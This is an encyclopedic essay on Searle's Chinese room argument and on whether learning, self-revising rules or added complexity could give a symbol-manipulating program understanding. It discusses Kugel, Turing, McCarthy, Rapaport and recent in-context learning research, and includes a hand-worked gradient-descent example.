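# Whether learning or added complexity can give a symbol-manipulating program understanding

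## Searle's argument that following symbol rules is not understanding

The Chinese room argument in the philosophy of mind concerns whether a computer could understand language simply by running the right program. The American philosopher John Searle concluded in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) that it could not. On his account, a program works on symbols by their form alone, much as a clerk might sort cards by the shapes printed on them, and no amount of sorting constitutes understanding what the symbols mean. Philosophers call the form of symbols and the rules that operate on it syntax, and they call what the symbols mean or refer to semantics.

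One common reply to Searle is that the program he imagined was too simple or too fixed, and that a program that learned, or was complex enough, would understand even though his did not. Whether this reply works depends on exactly what Searle argued, and he meant his argument to cover far more than the program in his story.

### The room and its target

Searle aimed his argument at research at Yale, where Roger Schank and his colleagues had written a program that answered questions about short stories, including questions whose answers the story never states. In one of Searle's examples, a man orders a hamburger in a restaurant, it arrives burned, and he storms out without paying. A human reader who is asked whether the man ate the hamburger will say no. Schank's program could give the same answer because it had a "script", a store of ordinary facts about what happens in restaurants, which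 it used to fill the gaps.

Searle used the term "strong AI" for the claim that an appropriately programmed computer really is a mind. Applied to Schank's program, this means that the machine literally understands the story and that the program explains how people understand it. Searle did not object to weak AI, the use of computers as tools for testing ideas about the mind. He said in a note that he was not attributing the strong claims to Schank. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, Schank had written in 1978 that his program "understands" stories. By 2015 Schank held that no computer could understand what a person tells it.

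Searle tests strong AI by asking what it would be like to do what the program does. He imagines himself locked in a room with a batch of Chinese writing. He knows no Chinese, so the characters are just squiggles to him. He then receives a second batch, with English rules for matching it to the first, and a third, with more English rules that tell him which shapes to hand back in response to which. The people outside call the first batch a script, the second a story and the third questions. They call what he hands back "answers" and the English rules "the program". He knows none of this, and he needs only to recognise the symbols by their shapes.

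Suppose the rules become so good, and he becomes so practised at following them, that nobody can tell his Chinese answers from a native speaker's. He also answers questions about English stories, as any English speaker would. He knows what the English stories are about but has no idea what the Chinese ones are about. He does everything a computer running the program does to produce the Chinese answers, so Searle concludes that the computer understands nothing either.

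If Searle is right, good answers do not prove understanding. The Turing test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950, counts a machine as intelligent if it can pass for a human in written conversation. The Chinese room would pass without understanding the conversation, so Searle's argument counts against the test.

Searle grants that understanding comes in degrees. He understands French less well than English, and German less well than French. But he says the computer's understanding "is zero", the same as that of a car or an adding machine. Anyone who thinks that more learning or complexity would gradually increase a program's understanding therefore has to explain how the program comes to have any. Searle is more cautious about strong AI's other claim, that the program explains human understanding. He says he has not shown it to be false, only that nobody has given a reason to believe it.

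### The argument in three premises

The story concerns one man and one language. In his 1984 book *Minds, Brains and Science* Searle set out the general argument behind it, which, following the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, comes to this:

1. Programs are syntactic. They consist of rules that apply to symbols by their form.
2. Minds have semantics. Thoughts have contents; they are about things.
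3. Syntax does not amount to semantics and is not sufficient to produce it.

Therefore no program, by itself, amounts to a mind or is sufficient to produce one.

Few people dispute that minds have contents, so the argument depends mostly on premise 3, the premise that the Chinese room supports. The man in the room has all the syntax but, Searle claims, none of the semantics. Formal logic also offers some support, because a logician who builds an artificial language first sets out the symbols and the rules for rearranging them, then assigns meanings to the symbols in a separate step.

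Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, went further and called the premise a "simple logical truth". But a logical truth does not need a story to support it. If the premise is true by logic, the room only illustrates it, and a critic can ask whether what holds for a logician's marks on paper also holds for a working machine. If the premise is a substantive claim about what could produce a mind, the argument depends heavily on whether Searle has described the room correctly. Most of the debate has treated the premise as a substantive claim.

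### Original intentionality and the powers of the brain

Some of the first critics pointed out that the symbols in the room do have meaning, since they are Chinese and anyone who reads Chinese can say what they mean. Searle's reply, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* recounts it, depends on where that meaning comes from. Intentionality is the property of being about something, as the belief that it is raining is about the weather. A sentence on paper is also about something, but only because people interpret it, and philosophers call this derived intentionality. A belief needs no interpreter, so its intentionality is original, or in Searle's word "intrinsic".

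On Searle's view, the symbols in the room have only derived meaning, as do the symbols in a computer. A computer asked for the sum of two and two will print "4", but it doesn't know that "4" means four, because the meaning is supplied by its programmers and users.

Daniel Dennett, a persistent critic of Searle, rejects the distinction between original and derived intentionality. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that all intentionality is derived, and that attributing beliefs to a person, an animal or a machine is only a method for predicting its behaviour. Other philosophers accept original intentionality but do not think it requires a conscious mind. A photograph of Turing is still of Turing when the viewer takes him for someone else, so perhaps one physical thing can be about another without anybody's interpretation.

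Searle later tied original intentionality to states that are at least potentially conscious, and by 2010 he described his conclusion as being about consciousness as well as intentionality. The 1980 argument does not directly support that change. Someone who takes understanding to be only a grasp of what symbols mean can hold that a program might understand without being conscious.

Searle argues that brains produce original intentionality through their causal powers, as plants produce sugar by photosynthesis. He accepts that machines can think, because he regards the brain as a machine that does. He allows that Martians made of different stuff might think too, and so might an artefact with causal powers equal to the brain's. But he denies that running a program can give a machine those powers. A computer simulation of a fire burns nothing down and a simulated rainstorm gets nobody wet, so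 he sees no reason to expect a simulation of understanding to understand anything.

The weakness of this positive view is that Searle does not specify which powers matter. Steven Pinker, as reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, suggests that they lie in the brain's patterns of connection, which carry out the right information processing. In that case a machine could share them. The fire and rainstorm examples also prove less than they seem to, because some imitations are the real thing. People with artificial legs, for example, really do walk. The philosopher David Chalmers proposes that a simulation of something is a genuine instance of it when the relevant property depends only on how a system's parts are organised. Wetness fails that test because it also depends on what the parts are made of. Searle and his critics disagree about whether understanding passes it, and examples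 drawn from weather or artificial limbs cannot settle the question.

### The systems reply

The reply Searle met most often accepts that he would understand no Chinese in the room. Its defenders say that the whole system understands Chinese, and that Searle is only one part of it, much like the central processor of a computer. The system also includes the ledger of rules, the scratch paper and the stock of symbols.

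Searle answers by supposing that the man memorises the rules and symbols and does all the calculations in his head. The man could then work outdoors, with the whole system inside him, and he still would not know what the Chinese word for hamburger means. Searle also rejects the suggestion that the man contains two subsystems, one that understands English and one that understands Chinese. He says they would be nothing alike, because the English one knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only that "squiggle squiggle" is followed by "squoggle squoggle". The only reason to believe that the Chinese subsystem understands, he says, is that its answers are good, and whether good answers are enough is the point in dispute. He adds that the same reasoning would credit a person's stomach and liver with understanding, since they can also be described as processing information.

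Several philosophers think the memorising answer fails. It relies on inferring "nothing in the man understands" from "the man does not understand", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Jack Copeland's counterexample to this kind of inference. In his example, modules in a person's brain solve tensor equations (advanced mathematics) when the person catches a cricket ball, yet the person may have no idea how to solve one. Similarly, something in the man might understand Chinese even though he does not.

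David Cole and Ned Block argue that memorising the rules would not turn the man into the system. The result would be closer to a case of multiple personality, with an English speaker and a Chinese speaker in one head. Cole points out that if someone asks the room in Chinese how tall it is, where it lives and what it had for breakfast, the answers will not give Searle's height, address or breakfast, because his memories and opinions play no part in producing them. If anyone understands the Chinese, it is somebody other than Searle, so we cannot tell from his ignorance whether anyone does.

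This seriously weakens the argument in its 1980 form, because the man's ignorance was its only direct evidence. But it does not show that anything in the room understands. Cole claims only that if running the program creates understanding, the operator is not the one who understands. Searle can still ask for a reason, apart from the fluent answers, to believe in this second mind. The physicist Roger Penrose, who sides with Searle here, finds it very implausible that a person's symbol-shuffling could produce a disembodied understanding without affecting that person's own awareness. The story alone does not settle the matter, so Searle has to rely more on the general premise that syntax is not sufficient for semantics, which does not depend on what the man notices about himself.

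### Programs, recipes and walls

Dennett attacks the argument at that more general level. He points out that a program on a shelf cannot cause anything, not even a simple addition. Somebody has to run it on a computer, which is a physical device in which some voltages cause others, so "syntax alone" is a poor description of a running program.

Chalmers made the same point in 1996 with a parody, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises. In the parody, recipes are syntactic, syntax is not sufficient for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe is not sufficient for making a cake. The conclusion is absurd, and the mistake is to treat baking as if it had only the properties of the written recipe. On this view, Searle makes the same mistake when he draws conclusions about a running program from the properties of its text.

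In 1980, Searle granted that a formal program has one causal power when it runs, which is to bring about the program's next stage. A particular machine will have other effects, but he called these irrelevant because the same program could run on a different machine that lacked them. It could run on water pipes, or on a computer Joseph Weizenbaum had described, made of toilet paper and small stones. Unlike a program, which doesn't specify what it runs on, a cake recipe calls for flour and heat, so following it also produces the chemistry.

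That saves Searle's argument only if understanding, like crumbliness, depends on the material. If understanding depends on which states cause which others, then the program determines whether any machine running it understands, including the toilet-paper one. Dennett accepts something close to this. He says that programming "is precisely what could give something a mind", though he doubts that the right programs could in practice run on anything except organic brains. Searle finds the toilet-paper case absurd, and his critics answer that intuitions about such strange machines are unreliable. Neither side has an independent way of showing what understanding depends on.

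By 1990 Searle was making a more basic argument, that syntax is not a physical feature like mass or gravity. A certain voltage counts as a 1 because people have agreed to treat it as one. He suggested that some pattern in the movements of the molecules in the wall behind him would match the structure of Wordstar, an early word-processing program, so the wall could be described as running Wordstar. Preston, a commentator on these arguments, separates two claims in them. The first is that everything computes, including walls. Searle conceded that a stricter definition of computation, one that required certain causal links between a program's states, could probably block that result. The second claim, which Searle thought deeper, is that computation is observer-relative, meaning that a thing computes only in relation to someone who treats its states as symbols. The contents of a mind do not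 depend on an observer in that way, so computation cannot give a mind its contents.

Chalmers, Block and John Haugeland reply to the wall example by asking what would have happened in other circumstances. If someone had pressed a different key, a computer would have gone into a different state, the one its program specifies. This isn't true of the molecules in the wall. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Georges Rey adds that a property can be missing from physics without existing only in an observer's interpretation.

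These replies answer the wall example fairly well, and they also challenge the deeper claim. That claim creates a problem for Searle too. If a computer's syntax is only our way of describing it, then the computer itself is a complicated physical system of causes and effects, and we cannot use a premise about syntax to determine whether such a system understands. His question about causal powers remains open, and he treated it as an empirical one.

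### What "any program" covers

Searle used Schank's restaurant program as an example, but he said his argument did not depend on its details. He wrote that the same argument would apply to the early language programs ELIZA and SHRDLU, and to any Turing machine simulation of human mental phenomena. A Turing machine is an abstract model of a computer that can carry out any procedure someone can spell out step by step. According to Searle, the man in the room can have "any formal program you like" and still understand nothing. By that claim, his argument already covers a program that rewrites its own rules and one with a billion rules, since both are formal programs.

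Some critics still hope that added complexity could produce understanding. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the futurist Ray Kurzweil agreed in 2002 that the computers of the day did not understand language, but expected more from future machines with "chaotic emergent methods that are massively parallel". Michael Shaffer argued in 2009 that there are possible worlds in which understanding emerges from complex manipulation of syntax. If he is right, Searle cannot claim that no program could ever be sufficient for understanding. But showing that this is possible does not identify a program that understands, or explain how complexity would produce understanding.

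The appeal to learning has its own difficulty, because a man with a pencil could also follow a learning rule, which is a procedure that changes a program's stored rules or numbers in response to data. Searle also lists learning, along with perception and understanding, among the things that the biology of the brain produces, so he would not accept that the program learns in the everyday sense. Since his argument covers any program, a defender of the reply has to find something that comes with learning or complexity, bears on meaning, and is more than further syntax. It might be a change in the physical workings of the machine, or a connection to the things its symbols stand for, which is what people who would put the computer inside a robot have in mind.

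## A rulebook that rewrites itself

### Turing's child machine

The idea of teaching a machine is thirty years older than the Chinese room. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) proposed writing a program for a child's mind, which would start with very little in it and learn the rest from a teacher. He guessed that a machine would need no more than about a billion binary digits of storage to do well in his test. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, so sixty people working at his pace would need about fifty years to write that much by hand. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with little mechanism and many blank sheets.

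The simplest teaching would use rewards and punishments. A punishment signal makes the machine less likely to repeat what it just did, and a reward signal makes it more likely to. Turing noted that these definitions do not assume that the machine feels anything. He also saw that this method alone would be very slow, because the pupil can receive no more information than the number of rewards and punishments. A child who had to discover the text of a poem this way would get a blow for every wrong guess. So he wanted the teacher also to give orders in a symbolic language. If the machine's memory already held the statement that everything the teacher says is true, then "Do your homework now" would lead, by inference, to the machine starting its homework. Turing had taught a small child machine a few things, though he admitted that his method was too unorthodox for the experiment to count as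 a success.

Turing offered the child machine as a way to pass his test, and said he had no very convincing positive arguments for his view that machines could think. He also wondered whether a mind, like an atomic pile, has to reach a critical size, a suggestion about complexity more than about learning. Other people later claimed that learning would supply the understanding missing from Searle's room.

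### Kugel's reply to Searle

The computer scientist Peter Kugel made that claim directly in *The Chinese Room Is a Trick* (2004), a commentary on Searle's 1980 paper in the journal that first published it. Kugel agrees with Searle that nothing in the room understands Chinese. But he thinks this is because the room is a defective simulation of a computer, which leaves out something that computers can do.

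Kugel gives the example of someone telling the room, in Chinese, that "bad" now means "good". A Chinese speaker would remember this and interpret later remarks accordingly. Kugel argues that the room cannot remember it, because the man follows a script that has no way to change itself. If someone then asks whether a "bad" restaurant is worth a visit, the room will answer by the old rule. A computer can avoid this limit because it can store its program in the same memory as its data and alter both. Kugel concludes that a program that could revise its own rules would have intentionality, and Searle declined to respond.

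Kugel is right that a room containing only a fixed list of questions and answers would fail his test. It would also fail many easier ones, such as repeating the name that a visitor gave a minute earlier. But Searle allowed any formal program, and the systems reply he discussed includes scratch paper. The English rules could require the man to copy two of the incoming shapes onto a yellow sheet, then check the sheet before he answers and treat the first shape as if it were the second. He would then pass Kugel's test without finding out that either shape has anything to do with good or bad.

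Kugel's positive claim, that the ability to revise rules would give a program intentionality, is more important. The reason may be that a speaker's meaning shows in how the speaker uses a word, so a system that changes its use of a word when someone tells it to is treating the word as meaningful. Many philosophers would find this argument attractive, but Searle would not, because it infers understanding from good performance.

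### One learning step by hand

Modern programs usually learn by adjusting numbers rather than by copying shapes onto a sheet, and the man can do that too. Suppose he has an unfinished line of Chinese and two shapes that might come next. His rulebook gives each shape a score, and both scores start at 0. To turn the scores into probabilities, he raises the number *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of the results. Since *e* to the power 0 is 1, each shape has a probability of 1/2.

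A slip of paper now arrives with the shape that really did come next, and it is the first one. The man works out the "loss", a measure of how wrong the prediction was. It is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that he gave to the correct shape:

−ln(0.5) = 0.693

A perfect prediction would have a loss of 0. The learning rule, called gradient descent, changes each score in the direction that reduces the loss. For this kind of loss the slope is easy to calculate. For the correct shape it is the probability minus 1, which is −0.5, and for the other shape it is simply the probability, 0.5. With a step size of 1, the man subtracts each slope from its score, so the scores become 0.5 and −0.5. The new probability of the first shape is

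*e*^0.5 / (*e*^0.5 + *e*^−0.5) = 1.649 / (1.649 + 0.607) = 0.731

and the loss falls to 0.313. If the same slip arrives again he repeats the procedure, with a smaller correction because the prediction was less wrong.

| | Score of first shape | Score of second shape | Probability of first shape | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before learning | 0 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.693 |
| After one step | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.731 | 0.313 |
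| After two steps | 0.769 | −0.769 | 0.823 | 0.195 |

The man can do this arithmetic with a table of exponentials, without knowing that the first shape means "rice". In a language model, billions of weights jointly produce the scores, and training calculates a correction for each one. That takes far more arithmetic, but it is as meaningless to the man as the first step.

Still, the rulebook now contains something its author did not put there. The first score rose because a Chinese speaker once wrote that shape in that place. If the slip had shown the other shape, the numbers would have moved the other way.

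### The rules that stay the same

Turing saw that a learning machine can seem paradoxical, because a machine's rules of operation should describe how it will react whatever happens to it, and so should not change. He answered that learning leaves the basic rules fixed and changes more modest ones that have "only an ephemeral validity". He suggested a parallel with the Constitution of the United States, presumably because it stays in force while ordinary laws change.

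In the worked example, the scores change but the instructions for updating them do not. A program that rewrites its instructions as well as its numbers can be divided the same way. Suppose all the changeable instructions are in a notebook and the man has one fixed page of English. Following the page, he reads the instruction at the bookmark, carries it out and moves the bookmark. If the instruction is to cross out a line of the notebook and write another, he does so. The fixed page is what programmers call an interpreter, a program that carries out another program. The man starts with the same notebook as the self-modifying program, and each later step depends only on what the notebook then contains, so he will write exactly what the program would have written. Ordinary computers work in much the same way, since a processor's circuits stay the same when a program alters itself.

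Searle holds that no fixed program is enough for understanding. For every learning program, there is a fixed program, an interpreter, that goes through all the same changes. So if he is right about every fixed program, he is right about learning programs too. It doesn't help the learning reply to insist that the interpreter is a different program from the one it interprets because it also has to look up each instruction. Searle needs only to assume that the man can do whatever the machine does, and looking up instructions gives the man no clue to what the symbols mean.

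The argument shows that learning adds no new kind of operation. It also rules out the popular position that Searle was right about all fixed programs but that learning programs are different because of what they do. But the argument depends entirely on Searle's case against fixed programs. Someone who thinks a room with a fixed rulebook could understand Chinese, even though the man in it doesn't, has no reason to change their mind if the program can also learn.

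The argument also leaves out where the numbers in the notebook came from. Suppose two notebooks contain the same numbers. One got them from years of training on letters by Chinese speakers. Somebody filled the other by rolling dice and happened to get the same numbers. The man would give the same answers with either. But some philosophers hold that the meaning of an inner state depends partly on what caused it. If they are right, the numbers in the first notebook could have a meaning that those in the second lack. An argument that compares only the steps of a computation cannot rule this out, because the steps are the same with both notebooks.

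Searle's general reply to the suggestion that outside input might help was that it would only add more symbols. In a version of the story described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a ticker tape in the corner of the room prints digits that come from a video camera, though the man doesn't know this. He has more work to do but understands no more than before. The philosopher Jerry Fodor replied in 1980 that Searle was right about programs on their own, but had shown only that one very strange connection to the world, through a man sitting in a robot's head, fails to provide meaning. Fodor thought other connections might succeed, but admitted that nobody knew which ones.

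Fodor was discussing robots, but his point also applies to training. If he is right, Searle's conclusion can be true as worded, since no program would be sufficient by itself. A trained machine might still understand, because it has a history as well as a program. This is a better defense of the learning reply than Kugel's argument that the power to revise rules is what matters.

### Passing Kugel's test with unchanged weights

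Large language models, which are neural networks that learn to predict the next word in a text, now provide a real example of Kugel's test. Developers usually fix a model's weights when training ends, so the model uses the same weights in every conversation. Yet a user can tell a current model that "bad" means "good" for the rest of a conversation, and it will generally answer accordingly. Researchers call this in-context learning. It works because the model takes the conversation so far as input each time it produces a word, so the user's instruction is still available to it, much as the man's instruction was still on his yellow sheet.

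In *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently* (2023), Jerry Wei and colleagues describe experiments close to Kugel's test. They gave models examples with the labels swapped, so that favourable reviews, for instance, carried the label "negative". Then they asked for the label of a new example. Small models mostly kept to the ordinary meanings of the labels, while the largest could override those meanings and follow the swap.

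In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025), Kayo Yin and Jacob Steinhardt studied how this happens inside the network by comparing two kinds of component in twelve language models. An "induction head" finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and copies what followed it. A "function vector head" produces a compact code for the task that a set of examples illustrates, such as giving the opposite of a word. When they disabled heads of each kind, they found that learning from a few examples depended mainly on the function vector heads, especially in larger models. So the ability seems to involve more than copying earlier text.

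In *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations* (2025), Core Francisco Park and colleagues placed familiar words such as "apple" and "bird" on a hidden grid, in positions unrelated to their meanings. They then showed a model long sequences of words produced by wandering from one square to a neighbouring one. Once the input contained enough of the sequence, the model's internal patterns for the words suddenly rearranged to match the grid, even though its weights never changed. When the words already had a strong order, like the days of the week, the grid still appeared in the patterns but did not displace the old order.

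It is tempting to say that the rules nevertheless changed in effect, and there is a mathematical result that makes this precise. Suppose that one part of a network multiplies its input by a weight of 2. Without the user's instruction its input would be 1 and its output 2. The instruction causes an earlier part of the network to raise the input to 1.5, so the output is 3. A weight of 3 acting on the original input would have given the same output. Benoit Dherin and colleagues, in *Learning Without Training* (2025), derive the general version for a simplified block of the transformer, the network design behind most language models. If *a* is the list of numbers that reaches a layer without the context, *d* is the difference that the context makes, and *W* is the layer's table of weights, then

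*W*(*a* + *d*) = (*W* + Δ*W*)*a*, where Δ*W* = (*Wd*)*a*ᵀ / (*a*ᵀ*a*)

The left side has fixed weights and a new input, and the right side has new weights and the old input. Both give the same output, so "the input changed" and "the rules changed" can describe the same process. Because the equation holds for any context, including a useless one, it doesn't explain why a model learns anything worthwhile from its context.

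If revising rules means altering the stored program, then a model with frozen weights passes Kugel's test without revising any rules, so passing doesn't show that a program has the ability he thought gave it intentionality. If Kugel instead counts the conversation as part of the model's rules, he should also count the man's yellow sheet as part of the room's rules, which means the room could already revise its rules.

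A defender of Kugel might object that the change doesn't last. Once the conversation ends, the model starts again from the same weights, unless other software has saved a note about the new use of "bad", whereas a person would remember it. But some people with severe amnesia cannot form lasting new memories and still understand what others say to them, so permanent change cannot be necessary for understanding. A better defence is that in-context learning results from training, in which the weights did change. That defence again relies on the system's history, which Kugel's test cannot reveal because it covers only how a program responds now.

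### Trial and error

Kugel had another reason to expect a lot from learning. In 2002 he argued that machines limited to computing can only fake intelligence, and that Turing had thought so too. He claimed that truly intelligent machines need enough "initiative", a word from a 1948 paper by Turing, to do more than compute. He had in mind learning by trial and error, which the philosopher Hilary Putnam and the mathematician E. Mark Gold had both analysed in 1965.

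An ordinary computation gives one answer and stops, whereas a trial-and-error procedure may change its answer any finite number of times. Its last answer counts as its result, although nothing marks that answer as final.

Trial-and-error procedures, which can revise their answers, can solve problems that ordinary computation cannot. Turing proved in 1936 that no program can correctly determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop or run for ever. A trial-and-error procedure can do this by answering "runs for ever", starting the program, and changing the answer to "stops" if the program stops. Its last answer is always right. But if the program is still running after a year, nobody can tell whether "runs for ever" is the final answer.

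Kugel is therefore correct that trial and error goes beyond ordinary computation in this technical sense. It also resembles how people learn languages, because a child can follow a wrong rule for months and then drop it without any signal that the new rule is right. But the man in the room could carry out every step of the procedure. The extra power comes from a looser definition of the result, as the answer that the procedure eventually gives and never changes again. Over any finite period, some ordinary program would do exactly the same things as the trial-and-error machine. If understanding depended on the difference between them, whether a machine understood a sentence today would depend on whether it revised its answers in the distant future, and there is no reason to believe that about machines or people.

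Kugel's reading of Turing has some support. In 1950 Turing wrote that intelligent behaviour presumably departs slightly from the completely disciplined behaviour of computation. He added that learned processes never produce completely certain results, because if they did, the machine could not unlearn them. But he said that the child machine would be a program in a digital computer. He seems to have expected an ordinary computer to behave less predictably, and does not seem to have thought that intelligence required a different kind of machine.

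### Who does the learning

If the numbers in the rulebook improve, who or what has learned? In *How Helen Keller used syntactic semantics to escape from a Chinese Room* (2007), the computer scientist and philosopher William Rapaport distinguishes the program, which is a static text, from the processor that carries it out (the man, in Searle's story) and the system, which is the processor running the program.

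In the worked example, the man may have become quicker at sums, but he knows no more Chinese. The program in the notebook now contains different numbers, but the notebook can't predict anything by itself. The whole system now predicts the next shape better. If learning means getting better at a task through experience, then the system is the learner, and we can infer little about it from what the man has learned.

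Chess is a clearer case than Chinese because people argue less about what it takes to play. In the 1940s Turing wrote a chess program for a person to carry out on paper. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the operator did not need to know how to play chess or even that the symbols were moves. Suppose such a program also had rules for changing itself after every defeat. Over several hundred games, its play might improve a great deal without the operator getting any better at chess or even learning how a knight moves.

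John McCarthy, the computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence", applied a similar distinction to the man who memorises the whole rulebook. In his *Letter to Scientific American about Searle article* (1989), he wrote that this man is running an interpreter that runs another program, as computers do all the time. He called the man's usual personality Man1 and the personality of the process the man carries out Man2, and argued that Man2 knows Chinese but Man1 does not. In his *Notes for Chinese Room symposium* (1990), he summed up his case against Searle in one sentence, accusing him of confusing the mental qualities of one process with those of another that the first process is interpreting.

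Searle could ask why anyone should believe that Man2 exists, and could ask the same about the second speaker that Cole and Block proposed. McCarthy's reason was that an observer who studied the machine's memory could match parts of it to beliefs and goals, and could then explain most of the machine's behaviour by supposing that it does what it believes will achieve its goals. He thought that if the behaviour was rich enough, finding a very different set of beliefs and goals that explained it equally well was about as likely as all the air in a room collecting at one end. He considered it optional to say that the system "really has" these beliefs, but added that we have no better basis for attributing beliefs to one another.

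Searle had already answered an argument of this kind in 1980. His question, he wrote, was what we attribute to other people when we say they have minds, not how we know that they have them. He thought this had to be more than a process and its output, since those could exist without any mental state. McCarthy's observer might find an excellent theory of the machine's behaviour, but Searle would still regard it as just a useful description. He could also refuse to call the improvement learning, since he counted learning among the products of the brain's causal powers. Rapaport objects to this in *Yes, She Was!* (2010). He argues that if all we know about these powers is that they produce understanding and learning, appealing to them is either circular or empty. The objection is fair and removes a reason for denying that the system learns, but it gives no reason to think that the system understands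 what it has learned.

### Deciphering the symbols

So far the man has remained ignorant of Chinese, but an intelligent person who handled Chinese sentences all day for years might start to work out what they meant.

McCarthy thought Searle had accidentally made a testable claim. In a 1990 article, Searle imagined that the man in the Chinese room gets bored and interprets the Chinese symbols as moves in a chess game, while somebody looking through the window interprets them as predictions about the stock market. Searle said the possible interpretations are unlimited because the symbols are purely formal. McCarthy replied that this is false for a text of any substantial length, and that codebreakers know it is false.

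The simplest kind of code replaces each letter of the alphabet with another. There are 26 × 25 × 24 × ... × 1 ways to do this, or about 4 × 10²⁶, so identifying the right one takes about 88 bits of information. A letter chosen at random would carry 4.7 bits, but McCarthy estimated that a letter of written English carries only about one, because English is so predictable. The difference of 3.7 bits per letter lets a codebreaker reject wrong solutions, which usually produce nonsense. Dividing 88 by 3.7 gives about 24 letters, close to the figure of 20 that McCarthy used. A coded message much longer than that almost certainly has only one solution. He expected Chinese to need more text, but no more than a few hundred characters.

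McCarthy also explained why interpretations like Searle's break down. Suppose somebody reads a Chinese sentence about a dog as a stock market prediction in which the character for "dog" means IBM. They can probably find meanings for the other characters that make the sentence work. But when the character for "dog" appears again, it still has to mean IBM, and other characters in the new sentence may already have meanings from the first. Soon the assigned meanings no longer make sense of the text. The reader can always rescue the interpretation by adding special rules, but the list of rules will grow as fast as the text. McCarthy guessed that a linguist with nothing but a Chinese novel could work out most of the words in a year or two.

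His argument works well against the claim that any interpretation is as good as any other, but it is weaker as evidence that the man could learn Chinese from text alone. The calculation about codes assumes that the codebreaker can recognise nonsense because they already know the underlying language, and the man in the room doesn't know Chinese. McCarthy's linguist would have to rely on other knowledge, for example that people in novels have names and talk to each other in short sentences. That might well be enough, because the linguist already has a language and a lifetime of experience, and can look for places where the Chinese text matches them. A program whose scores all start at 0 has no language or experience to compare with the text.

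If the man deciphers the Chinese, he will understand it, but that would not show whether the program does. In *Notes for Chinese Room symposium*, McCarthy's rules for a fair test forbid the man to translate the symbols into English or break them like a code, because he could then use his own knowledge of the world to write the answers.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the British philosopher Tim Crane argues in *The Mechanical Mind* that if Searle had memorised the rules, left the room and started to act in the world of Chinese people, he would soon have realised what the symbols meant. Crane accepts that if meaning needs the outside world to affect the room, then thinking cannot be simply manipulating symbols, and that Searle was right on that point.

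### Helen Keller at the water pump

Rapaport does not accept that last step. He thinks symbol manipulation is enough for understanding, and his main example is Helen Keller, the American writer who lost her sight and hearing to an illness at nineteen months. (Turing had also mentioned her, as proof that a pupil who lacks some senses can be taught if teacher and pupil can communicate somehow.) When Keller was six, her teacher Anne Sullivan gave her a doll and spelled "d-o-l-l" into her hand with finger movements. Keller copied the movements and was pleased to get them right, but she later wrote that she hadn't known she was spelling a word, or even that words existed. Over several weeks she learned to spell more words this way. Then Sullivan held one of her hands under running water while spelling "w-a-t-e-r" into the other, and Keller realised that the movements were names for things.

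Rapaport compares the weeks before this to life in a Chinese room, with Sullivan as the Chinese speaker outside who might reasonably have thought that her pupil understood. He explains Keller's escape with a theory he calls syntactic semantics. The water affected Keller's thinking only through sensations, so she connected one set of inner states, for the finger movements, with another set, for the water. This differs from the usual view of meaning as a relation between a word and something outside the mind. Syntax, as Rapaport uses the term, is the study of relations among the symbols in a single set. Once the mind represents both words and the things they name, he argues, the relations between those representations fall within one set, so they are syntax, and a computer can have them.

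He gives a smaller example from his own experience. He never studied the catalogue numbers of the Library of Congress, but he discovered by using them to find books that the first letter stands for the subject, the second is usually the author's initial, and the last figure is usually the year of publication. The more connections he made with what he knew about books, the better he understood the numbers. He sees no reason why the man in the room could not come to understand Chinese the same way.

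The philosopher Jason Ford objected in *Helen Keller Was Never in a Chinese Room* (2010) that Keller could feel the water, while the man in the room never has the chance to connect a Chinese symbol with his experience of the thing it stands for. The objection also applies to the library example, since Rapaport had the books in front of him.

In his reply, Rapaport says he had always meant the room to receive sights, sounds and other sensory input along with the Chinese, as in the proposal to put the computer inside a robot. He does not claim that anyone could learn everything about hamburgers by reading about them. This makes his theory more plausible, but it also means we can't draw conclusions from Keller's case about a program that learns from text alone.

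Ford thinks even sensors would not be enough unless the experience they provide means something to the machine before its program processes it. Rapaport answers that nothing has meaning in advance. He argues that we understand one set of symbols through another set that we already understand, and that to prevent an infinite regress, this chain must end with symbols we understand only through their relations to one another.

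Keller's life cannot easily settle the matter, because she knew a great deal before Sullivan arrived. She nodded for "yes" and pulled at people to mean "come". When she wanted to hunt for eggs, she put her doubled hands on the ground to suggest something round in the grass. She had also kept a sound for water, "wah-wah", from before her illness. At the pump she learned that finger movements could name things she had known for years. Ford can say that this earlier familiarity gave the movements their meaning, but Rapaport can say that the familiarity was itself a network of inner states, which a machine with sensors might build up in the same way. Rapaport's view requires that relations among inner states be enough to make some of them about water. The story of the pump cannot show that they are enough, because Keller's hand was in the water.

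## The liver, complex but without understanding

Some of Searle's critics appeal to complexity more than to learning. They accept that a program for answering a few questions about restaurants understands nothing, but think that a vastly more complex program might. One short answer is that the liver is also vastly complex and understands nothing.

### Searle's organs

Searle brought up the liver in his answer to the systems reply. He argued that if good answers and a program were reason enough to say that the whole room understands Chinese, then "stomach, heart, liver, and so on, are all understanding subsystems". A stomach also has inputs and outputs, and at some level of description it runs any number of programs.

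Searle expected critics to answer that the Chinese system handles information while the stomach only handles food. He replied that the man in the room finds no more information in the Chinese symbols than in the food he eats. In Searle's view, the information exists only for the people who interpret the symbols, and they could interpret the contents of the man's digestive organs as well. He then criticised McCarthy for writing in 1979 that a machine as simple as a thermostat can be said to have beliefs. Searle thought that a science of the mind should explain what distinguishes minds from thermostats and livers, and that a theory that attributes beliefs to everything cannot do this.

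His point was about information processing, and a thermostat, which is a very simple machine, illustrated it as well as the liver did. Using the liver's complexity to show that complexity is not enough for understanding is a different argument, and it has no clear author.

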